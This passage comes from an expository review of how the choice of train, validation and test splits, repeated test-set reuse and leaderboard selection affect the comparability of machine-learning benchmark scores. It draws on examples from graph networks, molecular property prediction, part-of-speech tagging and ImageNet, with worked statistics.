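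Ensembles are worth reporting too. Erickson and colleagues argue that a benchmark without them understates what each kind of model can achieve, and practitioners who want the best predictions already use them. In their experiments, an ensemble of all the kinds of model beat each kind alone, so a new model can be useful even if it doesn't score best by itself. In Li and colleagues' work on brain scans, averaging also avoided the worst errors of individual networks, which may matter more to a hospital than the average score.

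Reporting both the ensemble and single-model scores takes little extra work, because anyone who has built an ensemble has already trained its members. The single-model score should be the average of the members' scores, or the score of one member chosen on validation data.

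## Scores computed on different splits of the same dataset

Two papers that each report a single model built on the same extractor can still have scores that aren't comparable if they split the dataset differently. Sometimes the difference is easy to spot, as with the 10-class and 72-class tests on SUN or the 11 tasks missing from Anthropic's SWE-bench score. More often, both papers name the same dataset and metric, and their tables don't show that the test items differ.

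### What a new split changes

A split determines how much data a system learns from. Xu and colleagues gave COCO's size as 82,783 images. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that the "Karpathy" split, which many later captioning papers used, has 113,287 training images, plus 5,000 each for validation and testing. The same team trained on about 123,000 images for the official test server. A decoder trained on 113,287 images instead of 82,783 learns from 37% more data, which is an advantage unrelated to its design.

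Splits also differ in how difficult their test items are. BBBP is a set of about 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Chilingaryan, Tamoyan and colleagues (2022) found in *BARTSmiles* that most of their model's errors on BBBP came from roughly 30% of the test molecules. A split that puts fewer molecules of that kind in the test set will give the same model a higher score.

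Similarity between training and test items often has a large effect on scores. Chemists commonly group molecules by scaffold, the ring systems at a molecule's core and the chains that link them. A random split puts molecules with the same scaffold in both the training and test sets, while a scaffold split keeps each group in one set. In *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026), moving from random to scaffold splits raised one method's error by 38% on solubility in water, 83% on hydration energy and only 4% on lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), so no single correction would convert scores from one split to the other for all three properties.

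Finally, a split determines which data researchers can use to choose settings. If they have only a training and a test part, they may tune on the test part. Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms*, measured the effect for 11 methods that predict missing links in a network. On each of 60 networks, they chose settings once on the test links and once on separate validation links, then compared the two resulting test scores:

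$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{|\text{AUC}^{*}-\text{AUC}'|}{\text{AUC}^{*}}.$$

Here $\text{AUC}^{*}$ is the score with settings tuned on the test links and $\text{AUC}'$ is the score with settings tuned on the validation links. The average loss was 3.6%. It was 0.5% for a simple method that counts short paths and reached 15.6% for a more sensitive method on one type of network. With a fifth of the links held out for testing, a method called DeepWalk ranked first when tuned on the test links but not when tuned properly, on the validation links. Tuning may not explain the whole loss, because Jiao and colleagues attribute part of it in the neural networks to the smaller training set left after setting aside validation links.

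Tao Zhou, a co-author of the new study, had argued with Junming Huang more than a decade earlier about tuning on the test set. Zhou defended the practice, and Huang then withdrew his name from their joint paper. The new study's acknowledgements state that Huang was right.

### One shared test set or two separate ones

Even if two splits are equally hard, scores from different test items are noisier to compare than scores from the same items. Suppose an old model gets 80% right and a new one 82%. If each was scored on its own random test set, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary with other test items, is

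$$\text{SE}_{\text{separate}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of items. With 1,000 items each, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{1000}}=0.0175,$$

or about 1.75 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the new model could easily be the worse one.

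Now suppose both models answer the same 1,000 items, with these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 770 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 150 |

The items that both models get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Score each item +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If $b$ is the share of +1s and $c$ the share of −1s, the average is $b-c$, which equals the gap in accuracy. The variance of one item's score is the average square minus the squared average, so

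$$\text{SE}_{\text{shared}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.03-0.02^2}{1000}}=0.0089.$$

The standard error is now about 0.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7. Separate test sets would each need almost 3,900 items to give the same precision.

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the models were equally good, each of the 80 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a result at least as lopsided as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time.

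Sharing a test set makes a comparison more precise only to the extent that the models make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 30.8% of the items, and the two formulas would give the same result. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) provides a real example of partly shared errors. Two releases of a Russian language model answered the same 10,157 questions, and each got 8,120 right. They disagreed on 1,680 questions, and each was right on 840 of those. The paired standard error was 0.40 percentage points, while separate test sets of that size would have given 0.56.

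The paired formula requires each model's answer to each item, but a baseline copied from another paper is usually a single number. In *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks*, Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026) compared simple models with the published scores of a graph transformer called DGT. They had the same test molecules but not DGT's prediction for each one, so they made that comparison without a statistical test.

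Both formulas also assume that items are independent. Molecules with the same scaffold aren't, so Talkhan and colleagues resampled whole scaffold groups when they estimated uncertainty. The formulas treat the trained models as fixed, so they don't account for the change in training data that comes with a new split.

### The same graphs with another split

*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) examined how graph neural networks are evaluated on networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to predict each paper's topic from its words and links. At the time, researchers mostly tested new models on three such datasets, CORA, CiteSeer and PubMed, using a single published split of each, called the Planetoid split.

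Shchur and colleagues tested four architectures. GCN mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbours, GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, MoNet learns a more flexible filter, and GraphSAGE comes in three variants that combine neighbours differently. They used the same optimiser, stopping rule and search for settings for every model. For the main experiment, they drew 100 random splits of each of eight datasets and trained each model 20 times per split with different starting weights.

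They also compared four of the models on the Planetoid split and on one other random split with parts of the same sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | CORA, Planetoid | CORA, other | CiteSeer, Planetoid | CiteSeer, other | PubMed, Planetoid | PubMed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 69.5 | **68.6** | **79.0** | 69.5 |
| GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **71.0** | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
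| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | **70.7** |
| GraphSAGE (max pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The best model changes with the split on all three datasets. Shchur and colleagues call the new ranking completely different, which slightly overstates the change, since GraphSAGE is last on CORA and CiteSeer under both splits. But someone who ran GCN on the other PubMed split and copied MoNet's score from the Planetoid split would find GCN 8.2 points behind MoNet. When both models use the same split, GCN is 1.3 points ahead on one split and 1.2 points behind on the other.

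GCN's 9.5-point drop on PubMed, from 79.0 to 69.5, is far too large to be explained by the choice of test papers alone. With 1,000 test papers in each split, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. The choice of training papers probably matters more. Each split has only 20 labelled training papers for each of PubMed's three topics, and a few untypical papers among those 60 can hurt every model. All four models lost at least 6 points.

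This was an unusually bad split, though. Over the 100 random splits, GCN averaged 77.8% on PubMed with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so 69.5% is almost three standard deviations below average. Repeated training on the Planetoid split gave a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The ± 0.5 in a reported score of 79.0 ± 0.5 therefore includes the variation from starting weights but not the larger variation from the choice of split.

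The rankings change so easily because the best models are nearly tied. Averaged over the 100 splits, the top model leads the second by 0.3 points on CORA and CiteSeer and by 0.1 on PubMed. A plain neural network that ignores the citation links scores 58.2% on CORA, more than 23 points below GCN, and that gap is too large for any ordinary change of split to reverse.

### Choosing the folds in facial analysis

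Cross-validation tests every item once, but the scores still depend on how researchers form the folds. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Fold* for systems that detect which facial action units are present in an image. Action units are movements of particular face muscles, such as the ones that raise the corners of the lips.

They used BP4D+, a common benchmark, and divided the people in it into three folds. The system trained on two folds and was tested on the third, so it never saw the same person in both. They repeated this with four random assignments of people to folds and changed nothing else. The metric was F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms:

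$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses.

The 95% margin for each action unit was 1.96 times the standard deviation of its F1 across folds. The average margin over 12 action units was ±0.065. F1 varied most for rare movements. For example, pressing the lips together appears in 2.6% to 5.5% of the images in a fold, and its F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. Common movements had margins of about ±0.02. AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, varied about half as much as F1 on average.

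Hinduja and colleagues then listed 17 published results on BP4D+ from 2021 to 2026. The results range from 0.627 to 0.668, a spread of 0.041, and most differences between one method and the next were between 0.005 and 0.026. All these differences are smaller than 0.065, so Hinduja and colleagues concluded that much of the ranking can't be distinguished from noise.

That comparison overstates the noise. The ±0.065 is a typical margin for one action unit in one fold, while a published score is an average over all the action units and usually over all the folds, which cancels some of the variation. If the three folds vary independently, the margin for the published average would be about 0.013 if the action units also vary independently, and about 0.038 if they all rise and fall together. The margin for the difference between the scores of two papers that use different folds would be about 0.019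 to 0.053.

In either case, the smallest published gains are within the noise, but the gap between the best and worst methods may well be real. Hinduja and colleagues also accept as real progress the longer-term rise in F1 scores, from the mid-50s (on a scale of 0 to 100) for early neural networks to the mid-60s now.

### Two kinds of scaffold split

Random splits of the same dataset differ by chance, but splits made by different rules can differ systematically. In chemistry, two different splitting rules may have the same name.

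MoleculeNet, the standard collection of molecular benchmarks, recommends a scaffold split for BBBP. The usual procedure groups molecules by scaffold, sorts the groups by size, and puts the largest into the training set until it holds 80% of the molecules. It fills the validation set next and leaves the rest for testing. This procedure always produces the same split, and on BBBP every test molecule has a scaffold that no other molecule in the dataset shares.

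*Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (Adamczyk and Czech, 2024) describes the alternative, a "balanced" scaffold split, which puts only the very large scaffold groups into training and distributes the others at random. It also keeps each scaffold on one side of the split, but the test set is no longer made up of the most unusual molecules.

Sun, Dai and Yu (2022), in *Does GNN Pretraining Help Molecular Representation?*, trained the same graph network under both rules. The scores are AUROC times 100, without pretraining:

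| Dataset | Balanced scaffold split | Deterministic scaffold split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 92.2 | 74.8 | −17.4 |
| BACE | 87.4 | 80.1 | −7.3 |
| Tox21 | 79.2 | 75.9 | −3.3 |
| ToxCast | 69.1 | 66.0 | −3.2 |
| SIDER | 61.9 | 62.3 | +0.4 |

The splitting rule also changes how useful a method appears. In one of their experiments with simple input features, Sun and colleagues pretrained the network to predict hidden atoms and then to predict known biological activities. The average gain over the five datasets was 1.6 points on balanced splits, less than the variation between runs on those splits. On the deterministic split it was 3.8 points, about ten times the variation between runs on that split. Two papers that used different splits could reach different conclusions about whether this pretraining works, even if both reported their experiments correctly.

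Chilingaryan and colleagues collected BBBP scores for 13 systems, including their own, and marked four that they believed came from a non-standard split. The nine unmarked scores range from 0.643 to 0.764, and the four marked ones from 0.913 to 0.940. Ranking the systems by score would put the four marked ones on top, although Sun and colleagues' 17-point difference could account for most of that lead.

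It can be hard to find out which split a paper used. Adamczyk and Czech searched the code for GROVER, one of the marked systems, and found that it used balanced splits. The AttentiveFP paper describes scaffold splits on three datasets, but the code divides them at random. For D-MPNN, another marked system, Chilingaryan and colleagues cite a claim that the scores come from random splits, while Adamczyk and Czech describe them as balanced scaffold splits. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019), which introduced D-MPNN, includes results for both random and scaffold splits and explains that its scaffold splits change with the random seed.

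The confusion has continued. In *MolFM-Lite* (2026), 5 of the 32 scaffolds in the BBBP test set also occur in the training set, which neither rule would allow. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), moving from random to scaffold splits lowered a random forest's AUC on BBBP only from 0.972 to 0.959, a much milder effect than Sun and colleagues found. The paper cites MoleculeNet's procedure, which produces just one split, but averages over 200 scaffold splits. On the published split, Talkhan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.750 from a random forest. The two forests used different input features, but the split is probably the main reason for the 0.21 difference in AUC.

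Clearly labelling the split solves much of this problem. *Instructor-inspired Machine Learning for Robust Molecular Property Prediction* (2023) reports results on random scaffold splits in a separate table and describes these splits as "much easier" than the standard split.

### A split that changed by accident

Researchers can also change a split without knowing it. Beskorovainyi compared two releases of the Russian language model on its validation data and found that accuracy on one task, judging whether a sentence is acceptable Russian, apparently dropped from 0.909 to 0.647.

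The program that prepared the data used one random number generator for everything. For the new release, Beskorovainyi added alternative wordings for the answer options of some tasks, and choosing among them used extra random numbers. The program therefore shuffled every later task differently, which changed how that task's data was split into training and validation sets.

As a result, 90.3% of the new validation rows for the acceptability task had been in the old release's training data. A new random split would give about the same overlap, since 90% of the rows had gone into training. The old release's 0.909 was therefore mostly a score on sentences it had been trained on. It scored 0.650 on held-out rows, so the drop was almost entirely an artefact of this overlap.

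Neither release was good at the task. The validation data included sentences whose labels were hidden, and the program had wrongly marked these sentences as unacceptable. Without them, the new release scored 0.689, less than the 0.737 it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

Beskorovainyi fixed the generator by giving each task its own seed, derived from the task's name, so that changing one task can't affect another. Checking for shared rows then exposed a related error. On rows with identical text, the old release scored 0.722 on toxicity detection and the new one scored 0.954, but many of those rows now worded the answer options in ways the old release wasn't trained on. With the wording it was trained on, the old release scored 0.961. A fair comparison requires the whole input to match, including the answer options.

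### When the choice of split hardly matters

The 2015 remark by Xu and colleagues that splits hardly affect captioning scores is plausible for random splits with large test sets. The standard error of the gap between two models that are both about 80% accurate, each scored on its own test set, shrinks with the square root of the number of items:

| Items in each test set | Standard error of the gap |
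|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points |

These figures don't apply directly to BLEU and METEOR, which aren't accuracies, but noise in those scores also shrinks as test sets grow. The captioning groups tested on thousands of COCO images and trained on tens of thousands, whereas PubMed has 60 training labels. At that scale, a difference in splits is unlikely to explain a lead of 3 METEOR points, but it could easily explain the 0.4 BLEU-4 points between hard attention and Google's NIC.

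When test sets are small, only large gaps between scores are reliable. In *GLACIER* (2026), one baseline averages 0.787 on a small molecular dataset with a standard deviation of 0.121 over three scaffold splits, so it could swap places with almost any model ranked near it. Talkhan and colleagues found that, for predicting solubility and lipophilicity, giving a random forest better input features helped more than replacing it with a newer model. Their test sets had only 65 to 420 molecules, but this result held on the published split and on all ten others they tried. On solubility, the two effects differed by at least 0.36 in an error measure where good models score about 0.7.

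A larger test set doesn't make scores comparable when the splits follow different rules or when test items have leaked into training. BBBP's 17-point difference would remain with a million molecules if one rule kept selecting the unusual ones for testing. The split marks in Xu and colleagues' table are nearly enough information for comparing scores on random divisions of COCO, but a reader comparing BBBP scores would also need to know the rule that produced each split.

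## One official split or many random splits

If every paper uses one standard split, scores are comparable, but a whole field then uses the same test set for years. Researchers keep and publish the ideas that raise the score, so some apparent progress may only be a good fit to the items that happened to land in that set. The alternative is to shuffle the data and test on many random splits. Language researchers have argued over this since 2019, and part of the disagreement is about what a test score should predict.

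### Six taggers on twenty random splits

In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The usual test uses Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection, with a split that dates from 2002. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each presented as the state of the art. Three didn't compile or run properly. The other six were TnT, Collins's tagger, LAPOS, the Stanford tagger, NLP4J and Flair.

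On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the published order, and every difference was significant by McNemar's test. Gorman and Bedrick then retrained them on 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They did the same with OntoNotes, which has much of the same text, newly labeled by one experienced annotator. The last two columns count the random splits on which the newer tagger was significantly better.

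| Comparison | Gain on the standard split, in points | Penn Treebank, of 20 | OntoNotes, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Stanford's lead over LAPOS on the standard split almost never reproduced on the random splits, even though it was larger than NLP4J's lead over Stanford, which held on 39 of the 40.

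Gorman and Bedrick's conclusion that the Stanford tagger was overfit to the standard split is a little strong for the Penn Treebank. Stanford scored below LAPOS on only two of the 20 random splits, so it may have a small real lead. The random splits also had a stricter significance threshold, 0.0025 instead of the 0.05 used on the standard split, because Gorman and Bedrick applied the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. The OntoNotes results support their conclusion better, because Stanford scored below LAPOS on 14 of the 20 random splits.

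The long-run progress is clear. Flair's accuracy on the standard split is 1.28 points higher than TnT's, and the two largest gains between them were reproduced on every random split.

Gorman and Bedrick recommend adding random splits to the standard one, although they note that retraining Flair 20 times took more computing than many researchers have. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) used cross-validation on several datasets to estimate how likely one tagger is to beat another or to be practically equivalent to it.

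### Random splits can be too easy

The taggers generally scored slightly higher on the random splits. Gorman and Bedrick's explanation for this also shows a weakness in random splits, their proposed remedy. In the standard split, one training article contains the word "asbestos" 15 times, while the test set contains it once. A random split would scatter that article's sentences across the training and test sets, so the taggers would be tested on sentences from articles they had partly seen.

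Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that systems should be judged by their performance on new text, which random splits overestimate. They compared several ways of testing on seven language tasks. One put the longest sentences in the test set. Another, which they called adversarial, picked a random sentence and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, so that the test data differed as a group from the training data. They also collected new samples that a user would expect the system to handle, such as news from another agency or later headlines from the same sources.

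Because test sets differ in difficulty, they reported the share of a simple baseline's error that each system removes,

$$r=\frac{p_s-p_b}{1-p_b},$$

where $p_s$ is the system's score and $p_b$ the baseline's. The table covers six of the tasks:

| Task | Random | By length | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
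| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, including predicting how much correction a translation needs. Even the adversarial splits overestimated it on four.

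Standard splits predicted results on the new samples about as badly as random splits did. Søgaard and colleagues report a mean squared difference from the new-sample results of 0.179 for standard splits and 0.030 for random ones, but the 0.179 doesn't match their other results. For the five tasks that have a standard split, the recalculated figures are 0.050 for standard splits and 0.042 for random ones.

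Søgaard and colleagues also found that a ranking reversed on the new sample. Removing one layer from their tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge for tagging, the new sample may have been labelled by different people with slightly different labelling habits. In the swapped-words task, the new sample came from a different collection of books, so the large drop there reflects the change of source as well as the tendency of random splits to overestimate performance.

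Søgaard and colleagues would prefer several independent test sets, with deliberately biased splits as a fallback. But there are many ways to make a split hard, and the choice affects the score. In an example from *Splytters* (2026), which introduces a software library with 31 splitting methods, one classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. Such splits are useful for finding a system's weaknesses, but scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same split.

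### A fourth part for tuning

Researchers can overuse a test set however they draw it. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) traces some of the overuse to a change in how people train models. Researchers train neural networks over many passes through the training data and usually keep the version that scores best on the validation data. This makes validation scores too optimistic for comparing designs, so researchers compare designs on the test set instead. In a sample of papers from a leading language conference, half of those from 2010 evaluated fewer than four new models on test data, compared with a quarter of those from 2020.

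If a test set stays reliable for $N$ evaluations and each paper makes $m$ of them, it lasts for $N/m$ papers. To limit use of the test set, Van der Goot proposes a fourth part of the data, the tune set, for deciding when to stop training. Researchers can then compare designs on the validation set and use the test set only to confirm the final choice.

He tried this with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, on nine collections of text. Test scores didn't change significantly, even though the procedure often selected different settings. That is a reasonable result for a proposal meant to protect the test set without losing much accuracy. The paper's results table doesn't show the clear improvement for one parser that its conclusion mentions.

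### The best of many noisy scores

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if nobody tunes on the test set. Suppose two methods are each truly 80% accurate, and the luck of the test items gives each a score of 79% or 81% with equal probability. The better score is 79% only when both are unlucky, so on average it is

$$0.25\times79+0.75\times81=80.5.$$

The excess grows with the number of methods and shrinks with the size of the test set. For $m$ independent methods with the same true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test items, the best score is on average about

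$$p+c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for 10 methods, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 80% accuracy and 1,000 test items, the winning score would be about 81.9%, 83.2% or 84.1%, although no method is better than any other.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives a more extreme example. A person guessing 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 people guess independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. If a contest reported only the winner, that person might seem able to predict coin flips.

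They argue that "state of the art" should mean the best method's true performance, which the highest observed score overestimates. In their simulation, 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, produce an average top score of 91.7% on 3,000 items. The average top score falls to 91.0% under more realistic assumptions, where the classifiers differ in ability, with the best at 90%, and tend to make the same mistakes.

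An inflated record also makes real improvements hard to recognise. By the usual standard, a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.1% would be significantly better than one at 90%, but it would have only a 10% chance of reaching the 91.7% that the luckiest of 1,000 worse classifiers achieves on average.

Møllersen and Holsbø applied their analysis to three contests on Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions. They moved the observed scores towards a common value until simulated noise reproduced the winning score. In a contest on predicting obesity, this lowered the estimate for the best method from 91.2% to 90.5%, and about a quarter of the 3,558 teams had scored above the lower figure. In a contest on diseases of cassava plants, the winner led by 0.9 points on about 15,000 images, and luck is unlikely to explain a lead that large.

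Their third estimate is less convincing. The winner of a contest on detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, had an AUC of 0.949, and they estimate that the best method's true AUC was 0.899. But almost two-thirds of the teams scored above 0.899. If no method's true AUC were higher than that and the errors were independent, as the analysis assumes, we would expect at most about half the teams to score above it. Either the test set was unusually easy for everyone or the estimate is too low. Møllersen and Holsbø say that assuming independence exaggerates the correction. The winning score is probably still too high, because fewer than 2% of the images showed melanomas, which made the AUC noisy.

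### Why ImageNet's rankings mostly survived

Repeated tuning on a test set could in theory cause much larger errors than picking the highest score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the two cases. If researchers choose $k$ models without looking at the $n$ test items, the largest error in the measured accuracies is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they use earlier test scores to choose later models, it can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most papers use as a test set, these expressions give roughly 1 and 14 percentage points.

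Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked what had happened after almost a decade of reuse. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using the original image sources and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Then they ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed:

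| ImageNet model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If later models had gained mainly by fitting the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, it grew. A straight line fitted to the ImageNet results gives

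$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old images corresponds to 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the figure is 1.69.

The new images seem to have been harder. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers which candidate photographs showed a given class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set when they used the photographs workers selected most often, but 11.8 points lower when they tried to match the old images' selection rates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in those rates had biased the matching. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

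These results are compatible with Møllersen and Holsbø's argument. Selection inflates the winning score, but it doesn't necessarily change the ranking of methods whose scores are far apart. The ImageNet models range from 21% to 83% accuracy. If 1,000 independent models all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them on 50,000 test images would be only about 0.6 percentage points too high.

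The models also make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Shared mistakes make a ranking more stable, as in any paired comparison.

The order changed near the top, where the differences are small. PNASNet fell from first to third, and its score on the new images is the same as NASNet-A's to one decimal place. Stanford's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS was even smaller. Results on a long-used standard split can therefore be good evidence of progress over several years but poor evidence about which of two closely ranked methods is better. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute error rates.

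Recht and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, and it comes from two image datasets with large test sets. Rankings can be much less stable on small datasets. On all three citation datasets, a new split changed which graph network performed best.

### Why repeated splits aren't independent

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, separates two questions that people often mix when debating splits: which of two trained models is better, and which learning algorithm is better. A paired test on a large shared test set can answer the first. The answer to the second has to allow for different training data. Repeated splits address the second question, but their results are easy to misread.

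When two methods are compared on 20 random splits of a dataset, the 20 differences are not independent. With 90% of the data in training, any two training sets share about 90% of their items. If the dataset happens to favour one method, most of the splits will favour it too.

Let $d_1,\dots,d_J$ be the differences on $J$ splits, with mean $\bar d$ and sample variance $S^2$. If each difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $r$, then, as with the averaged predictions of an ensemble,

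$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,r\right),\qquad E(S^2)=\sigma^2(1-r).$$

The ordinary paired t-test estimates the variance of $\bar d$ as $S^2/J$. When the differences are positively correlated, this estimate is too small because the true variance is larger than $\sigma^2/J$ and $S^2$ underestimates $\sigma^2$.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that takes $r$ to be the share of the data in the test set, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{test}}+n_{\text{train}})$. Dividing the first formula by the second then gives

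$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)}{E(S^2)}=\frac1J+\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

The corrected test therefore replaces $1/J$ with $1/J+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. For ten 90/10 splits, this increases the value from 0.1 to 0.211 and multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{2.11}$, or about 1.45.

The correction matters more as the number of splits rises. In a worked example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), one method leads another by an average of 0.025 over 50 random 90/10 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives $p=0.000055$ and the corrected one $p=0.091$. More splits can't reduce the corrected standard error below a third of the standard deviation, because they reuse the same data and $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ stays at 1/9.

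In a May 2026 preprint, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues measured how often researchers wrongly treat cross-validation folds as independent. They searched highly cited journals for papers that used cross-validation to compare models. Of the 210 papers that described a suitable test clearly enough to check, 204 (97%) had made this mistake. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in papers that shared data and code.

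They then simulated comparisons with no real difference by making two copies of a dataset, shuffling the same share of labels at random in each, and training the same algorithm on both. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such comparisons. Over 420 scenarios, the ordinary paired t-test found one about 19% of the time after one round of 10-fold cross-validation, and 77% after 30 rounds. With still more rounds, the rate approached 100%.

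Nadeau and Bengio's correction helped considerably but wasn't fully reliable. With 10-fold cross-validation, the false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios, although the correction worked in a second kind of simulation. Ordinary cross-validation can't estimate $\sigma^2$ and the correlation $r$ separately, so the test has to assume a value for $r$. The test gives too many false positives if the true correlation is higher than assumed, and misses real differences if it is lower. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) describes a setting where the correction usually overstates the variance.

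Zeng and colleagues' own test, SHARP, repeatedly divides the dataset into two random halves and runs cross-validation within each. The halves share no items, so their results are independent, which lets the test estimate both unknowns. SHARP kept false positives near 5% in nearly all scenarios. However, its models train on less than half the data, which could change the result if one method needs more data than the other.

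### Splitting by time, person or source

Statistical corrections can't fix a split that tests for the wrong situation. The test data should differ from the training data in much the same way as the cases the system will meet in use. A random split is suitable when new cases will come from the same people, documents and period as the training data. For example, a keyboard that learns from its owner's typing should be tested on more of that owner's typing.

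A system that will diagnose new patients needs a split that keeps all of a patient's scans on the same side. Otherwise, it can score well by recognising patients instead of the disease. Having relatives on both sides can cause a milder form of this problem, so *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which predicts cognitive ability from brain scans, takes family membership into account when forming folds. If a system will be used in other hospitals or on other newspapers, the test set should contain whole hospitals or newspapers that are not in the training set.

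A system that will be used on future data needs a split by time, with the older items in training. Three of Søgaard and colleagues' new samples were split this way. Error reduction was lower on the later data than on random splits, falling from 0.125 to 0.091 for emojis in tweets from the following day, from 0.681 to 0.618 for news classification in the final year of the data, and from 0.095 to 0.069 for headlines from 2004 after training on 1998 to 2003. These drops are better evidence against random splits than the larger drop on swapped words, because the later data came from the same source as the training data.

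Splits by patient or by time leave fewer independent test cases than the number of items suggests. Ten thousand scans from 20 patients can measure performance on those patients precisely, but they are still a sample of only 20 people. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling patients, not scans. A time split needs several cut-off dates to show whether one model's lead lasted beyond a single unusual month.

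## How much reported progress remains when conditions are matched

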